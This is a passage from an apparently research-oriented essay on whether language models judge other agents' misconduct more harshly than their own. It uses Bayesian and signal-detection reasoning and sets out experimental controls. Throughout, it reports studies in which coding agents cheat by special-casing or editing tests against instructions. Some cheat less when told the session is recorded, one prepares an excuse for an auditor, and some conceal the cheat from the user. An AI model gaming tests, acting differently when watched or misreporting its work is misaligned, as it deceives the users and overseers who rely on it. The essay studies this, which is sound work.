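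Another of Ghosh's experiments bears on recognition. On 60 of the altered tasks, Sonnet cheated 22 times, compared with 6 times when he added the sentence "This session is recorded." to its instructions. The sentence states no rule about special cases, so a model that did not associate them with disapproval would seem to have no reason to write fewer of them when recorded. The sentence might instead have made the model more careful in general, and Ghosh cannot say whether it reminded the model of the norm or threatened detection. In either of his two readings, the model already had the norm available. But the result leaves open whether the norm played any part in the 22 runs in which Sonnet cheated without the sentence.

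How an evaluator sets up the task also affects which standard a model applies. Sonnet 5.5 special-cased the test in 43% of Ghosh's problems where a single test required a wrong answer. Ozer and Nti told it to follow the specification, and it never cheated in their 120 episodes. The problems differed too, so the wording may explain only part of the gap.

### How much a condemnation should change the estimate

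Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that the agent recognised it was doing wrong when it edited the tests. The model then condemns the edits in a transcript attributed to another agent. How much this should change her estimate depends on how likely the model was to condemn them with and without that recognition.

If the agent had recognised the wrong, she would expect a later condemnation 95% of the time. If it hadn't, she would still expect one 80% of the time, because editing tests looks bad to almost any reader whom someone has asked for an assessment. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent recognised the wrong becomes

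(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

She has learned almost nothing from the condemnation. With a judge like Ghosh's, which flagged every cheating run, both likelihoods would be close to 1 and the probability would stay at 0.5.

She can do better by showing the model only what the agent had seen up to the moment of the edit. She removes the user's later complaint, the failure of the program and the agent's own final report. An agent that missed the wrong may have done so because its instructions were ambiguous, and a reader with the same instructions would then often miss it too. Suppose the model now condemns the edit 90% of the time if the agent had recognised the wrong and 40% of the time if it had not. A condemnation gives

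(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) ≈ 0.69

This is a real improvement but still far from proof, and asking the model again won't make her certain. Three condemnations would raise the probability to about 0.92 if they were independent, but three answers from the same model to the same transcript share whatever standard produced the first one.

The agent's reasoning can be much stronger evidence. Suppose agents that recognise a wrong write something like "this feels like cheating" before the act 30% of the time, and agents that don't recognise it write this 1% of the time. Finding such a remark raises the probability that the agent recognised the wrong from 0.5 to 0.97, while finding none lowers it only to 0.41, because most agents that recognise a wrong don't write such a remark.

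### Five explanations

A model can judge another agent more harshly than its own conduct would suggest, or more harshly than it judges itself for the same conduct. Research on people suggests five explanations, and more than one can apply to the same verdict.

| Explanation | Human finding that suggests it | What could play the same part in a model | Result that would tell it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
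| The model recognised the wrong and excused it | Valdesolo and DeSteno's participants stopped favouring themselves while they were memorising digits | Reasoning that identifies the act as a cheat and then redescribes it as acceptable | The objection appears in the acting run before the act, and the model judges itself more harshly when it cannot reason about an excuse |
| The actor and the judge had different information | Baumeister's offenders and victims gave different accounts of conflicts | Ambiguous instructions or failed attempts that the transcript omits, or later consequences that it includes | The gap closes when the judge reads exactly what the agent had read when it acted |
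| The attribution itself changed the verdict | Weiss and Burgmer's participants judged the same imagined wrong more mildly in a friend than in a stranger | The author named in the prompt, or the place of the act in the model's own turn | The verdict changes when only the name or the place changes |
| Judging differs from acting | Most of Batson's participants took the good task, and few called this moral | Choosing the next command in pursuit of a goal, compared with answering a question about right and wrong | In a fresh context the model condemns its own act as severely as another agent's, and it repeats the act when it gets the task again |
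| The model condemns others readily | In Dong and colleagues' study, approval-seekers who minded injustice more blamed a co-worker more, but not themselves | Training to find faults, or a request for review that implies there is one | The model also flags more clean transcripts when the prompt attributes them to another agent |

The excuse explanation is the only one of the five that supports step 4, and there is some direct evidence for it. After Ozer and Nti had announced a human auditor, a Qwen model edited a test file against instructions and prepared its defence before anyone had objected, reasoning that the auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary". But Ozer and Nti found their examples by searching the transcripts for them, so we don't know how common such reasoning is.

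If a model were lenient because it reasoned its way to excuses, more reasoning should make it more lenient, but Khullar and colleagues found no consistent effect. This is evidence against the excuse explanation, at least for the one model and task on which they tested this. However, a model might also have learned to be lenient without working out a reason each time.

A model's actions can differ from its judgments even if it judges itself as harshly as it judges others. In a separate part of their study, Ozer and Nti gave the same models workplace dilemmas that offered shortcuts, such as marking a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. Kimi K3 also rejected all 200 and cheated in 83 of 120. The dilemmas and the coding tasks were different situations, so this is weaker evidence of a gap between judgment and action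 than Reblitz-Richardson's finding that a model can choose an option it has just judged wrong.

Kimi also disclosed what it had done, at least partly, in all 83 episodes in which it cheated, which is evidence against the idea that a model that breaks a rule will try to hide it. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in all 120 of its episodes and never clearly explained the conflict to the user. Two models can therefore both cheat but report it very differently, which is another reason not to infer what an agent knew from what it says afterwards.

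### When only the threshold has moved

A model's general readiness to condemn is easy to mistake for a failure to see its own faults. Suppose it reviews a set of transcripts, some violating and some clean. The prompt presents them once as another agent's work and once as its own. These are the shares it flags, again with invented numbers:

| | Presented as another agent's | Presented as its own |
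|---|---|---|
| Violating transcripts | 90% | 60% |
| Clean transcripts | 30% | 5% |

The model judges its own transcripts less harshly even when they are clean, which suggests that the 30-point gap on violating transcripts doesn't mean it fails to recognize its own violations.

Signal detection theory separates these possibilities. It treats the judge as giving each transcript a suspicion score and flagging it if the score exceeds a threshold. The scores of clean transcripts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and those of violating transcripts follow one centred on a higher number, d′ ("d-prime"). Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The larger d′ is, the better the judge can tell the two kinds apart, wherever it puts its threshold.

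When the transcripts appear to come from another agent, the model flags 30% of the clean ones, which puts its threshold at 0.52. It flags 90% of the violating ones, so their centre must lie 1.28 above the threshold. When they appear to be its own, the corresponding numbers are 1.64 and 0.25. Then

d′ for another agent's transcripts = 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8

d′ for its own transcripts = 1.64 + 0.25 ≈ 1.9

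The model separates violations from clean work about equally well in both cases. Only its threshold for flagging a violation differs, at 0.52 for another agent's work and 1.64 for its own. This is still a double standard, and in practice a bad one, since 40% of the model's own violations go unflagged. But it doesn't support the idea that the model recognizes a wrong and then excuses it, because the model is also more lenient toward its own clean work.

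An excuse should affect mainly the violating transcripts. If the model had flagged 30% of the clean transcripts in both conditions, d′ for its own work would have been 0.52 + 0.25, or about 0.8. The gap in flagged violations would still be 30 points, so readers need the clean transcripts to tell the two patterns apart.

In the coding tests by Khullar and colleagues, the ratings seem to have become worse at separating working patches from broken ones, as well as shifting in threshold. AUROC, which measures this separation and does not depend on any threshold, fell from 0.99 to 0.89 in the same-turn format. If the ratings followed the two bell curves, d′ would have fallen from about 3.3 to 1.7. Part of that fall may come from the rating scale, which left little room for the ratings of working patches to rise.

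### What a fair comparison needs

Each of the rival explanations calls for a control, and the noise in models' answers and the choice of runs call for two more:

- A neutral baseline, in which the judge reads the act with no author named.
- Equal information, so that the judge reads what the agent had read when it acted, and nothing that came later.
- Clean transcripts among the violating ones, so that one can estimate d′ and the threshold separately.
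- Separate changes to the label and the position, because naming an author and placing the act in the model's own turn can have different effects.
- Repeated samples of each judgment, because a model can answer the same question differently from one time to the next.
- No selection on who transgressed, so that the comparison covers all of an agent's runs instead of only those in which it misbehaved.

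A complete design needs only 2,400 judgments. It uses 20 violating and 20 clean transcripts, half of each written by the model and half by another model. Each transcript appears with three author labels (the model itself, another agent, no author) and in two positions (the user's turn and the model's own). This gives 240 combinations, each sampled ten times.

Researchers have to check that the transcripts they treat as clean really are. In Ghosh's study, the five honest runs that the judge flagged all contained odd behavior. In three, the agent had adapted its code to fit a test that contradicted the task's description because of a mistake in the original problem. In the other two, it had tried to install software over a network it could not use. Counting these flags as false alarms would make the judge seem harsher than it was.

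It is hard to give a judge only the information the agent had when it acted. The judges in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* see only what the agent could see, so they don't have the advantage of knowing hidden facts. But a full transcript also includes what the agent saw after the act. Ghosh's judge caught every cheat when it read only the final reports, but those reports already disclosed the special case.

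It is also advisable to collect the two verdicts in separate conversations. Ozer and Nti had models choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later, and measured how quickly a reward lost value with delay. Telling the models that they were under pressure made this rate 2.8 times higher in a fresh conversation, and 12.6 times higher when the same sentence followed an earlier set of answers. Ozer and Nti suggest that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer. If a model rates its own act and then another agent's in one conversation, the second verdict may differ for that reason alone. Human participants who give both ratings may tend to stay consistent instead.

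Sampling verdicts on the same transcripts repeatedly doesn't replace testing a variety of transcripts. If a model flags 60% of 200 independent cases, the standard error (the typical chance error in that percentage) is about 3.5 points. If the 200 judgments are instead ten samples of each of 20 transcripts, and the model nearly always gives the same answer about the same transcript, the standard error is closer to 11 points. The samples must also be independent. Reblitz-Richardson found that his program had used the same sequences of random numbers for every scenario. Allowing for this widened the affected margins of error by 10% to 48% and changed three of his conclusions.

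In the human experiments, selfish actors judged themselves, while the observers included people who would have refused. Using the same model as actor and judge removes that difference, but the researcher can still introduce a selection effect by keeping only the runs in which the model did wrong. In those runs, something in the context made the act look acceptable, and a judge that reads the same context may find it acceptable too.

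Reblitz-Richardson measured how large a selection effect can be. In scenarios where the model Tulu 3 was drawn to the wrong option, he found that temptation widened the gap between how it acted and how it judged by 0.051, with an interval from 0.023 to 0.079. He then applied the same filter to the versions without temptation and reversed the comparison, which produced a gap of about the same size. Selection alone could therefore explain the result for Tulu 3, but most of the gap for OLMo-3 remained after the same check.

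The code-risk test by Khullar and colleagues has a similar limit. They kept only patches where a model had followed a planted instruction to write insecure code, which makes sense for studying whether models catch their own bad work. In their computer-use tests, they also left out cases where a model would not accept that it had taken a harmful action. Some of those refusals may have expressed the model's strongest disapproval, so leaving them out could make models look more lenient toward themselves than they are.

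### Do the human findings apply to models at all?

One might object that findings from psychology experiments with coin flips and dull tasks may not apply to language models. A model has no reputation to protect among fellow students and, as far as anyone has shown, no guilt to relieve. It also doesn't remember the act in a new conversation.

The objection is partly right. In the human scenario studies, changing a word in the story to change who did the act is often enough to change the verdict. In the models that Khullar and colleagues tested, naming the author had very little effect, but the position of the text in the conversation, which has no obvious human counterpart, had a large one. The human findings also give no clear prediction for models, since people are sometimes lenient toward themselves, sometimes even-handed and sometimes harsher on themselves than on others.

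Ozer and Nti report that models' answers contained 146 times as many excuses when they chose a shortcut as when they refused one. But that figure comes from dilemmas where the researchers asked the models to assume human-like impulses, including stress and a drive for self-preservation. With that instruction, the models chose the shortcut in 64 of 700 answers, compared with 1 of 700 when they answered as themselves. This weakens the evidence that models make excuses for their own wrongdoing, because the excuses mainly show that the models can follow a request to imagine being human.

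Some of the coding agents produced similar excuses without being asked to play a human. Ozer and Nti accept that the models probably learned these phrases from human writing, and they claim only that the behaviour is analogous, not that a model feels temptation or strain. Their position is defensible, but it limits what an excuse can prove. A person's excuse suggests that he felt accused, whereas a model may produce one only because such sentences usually follow a broken rule in its training text. An excuse that names the rule and comes before the act is still evidence that the model had registered the rule.

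The controls are needed whether or not models resemble people. If one smoke alarm is more sensitive than another, it will go off more often, and one has to test both in clean air before concluding that the less sensitive one cannot detect smoke. Two judges with different information can likewise reach different verdicts, whether they are students, language models or one of each. Psychologists adopted these controls because their early results were hard to interpret without them, and someone who thinks that models are nothing like people would need the same controls to show it.
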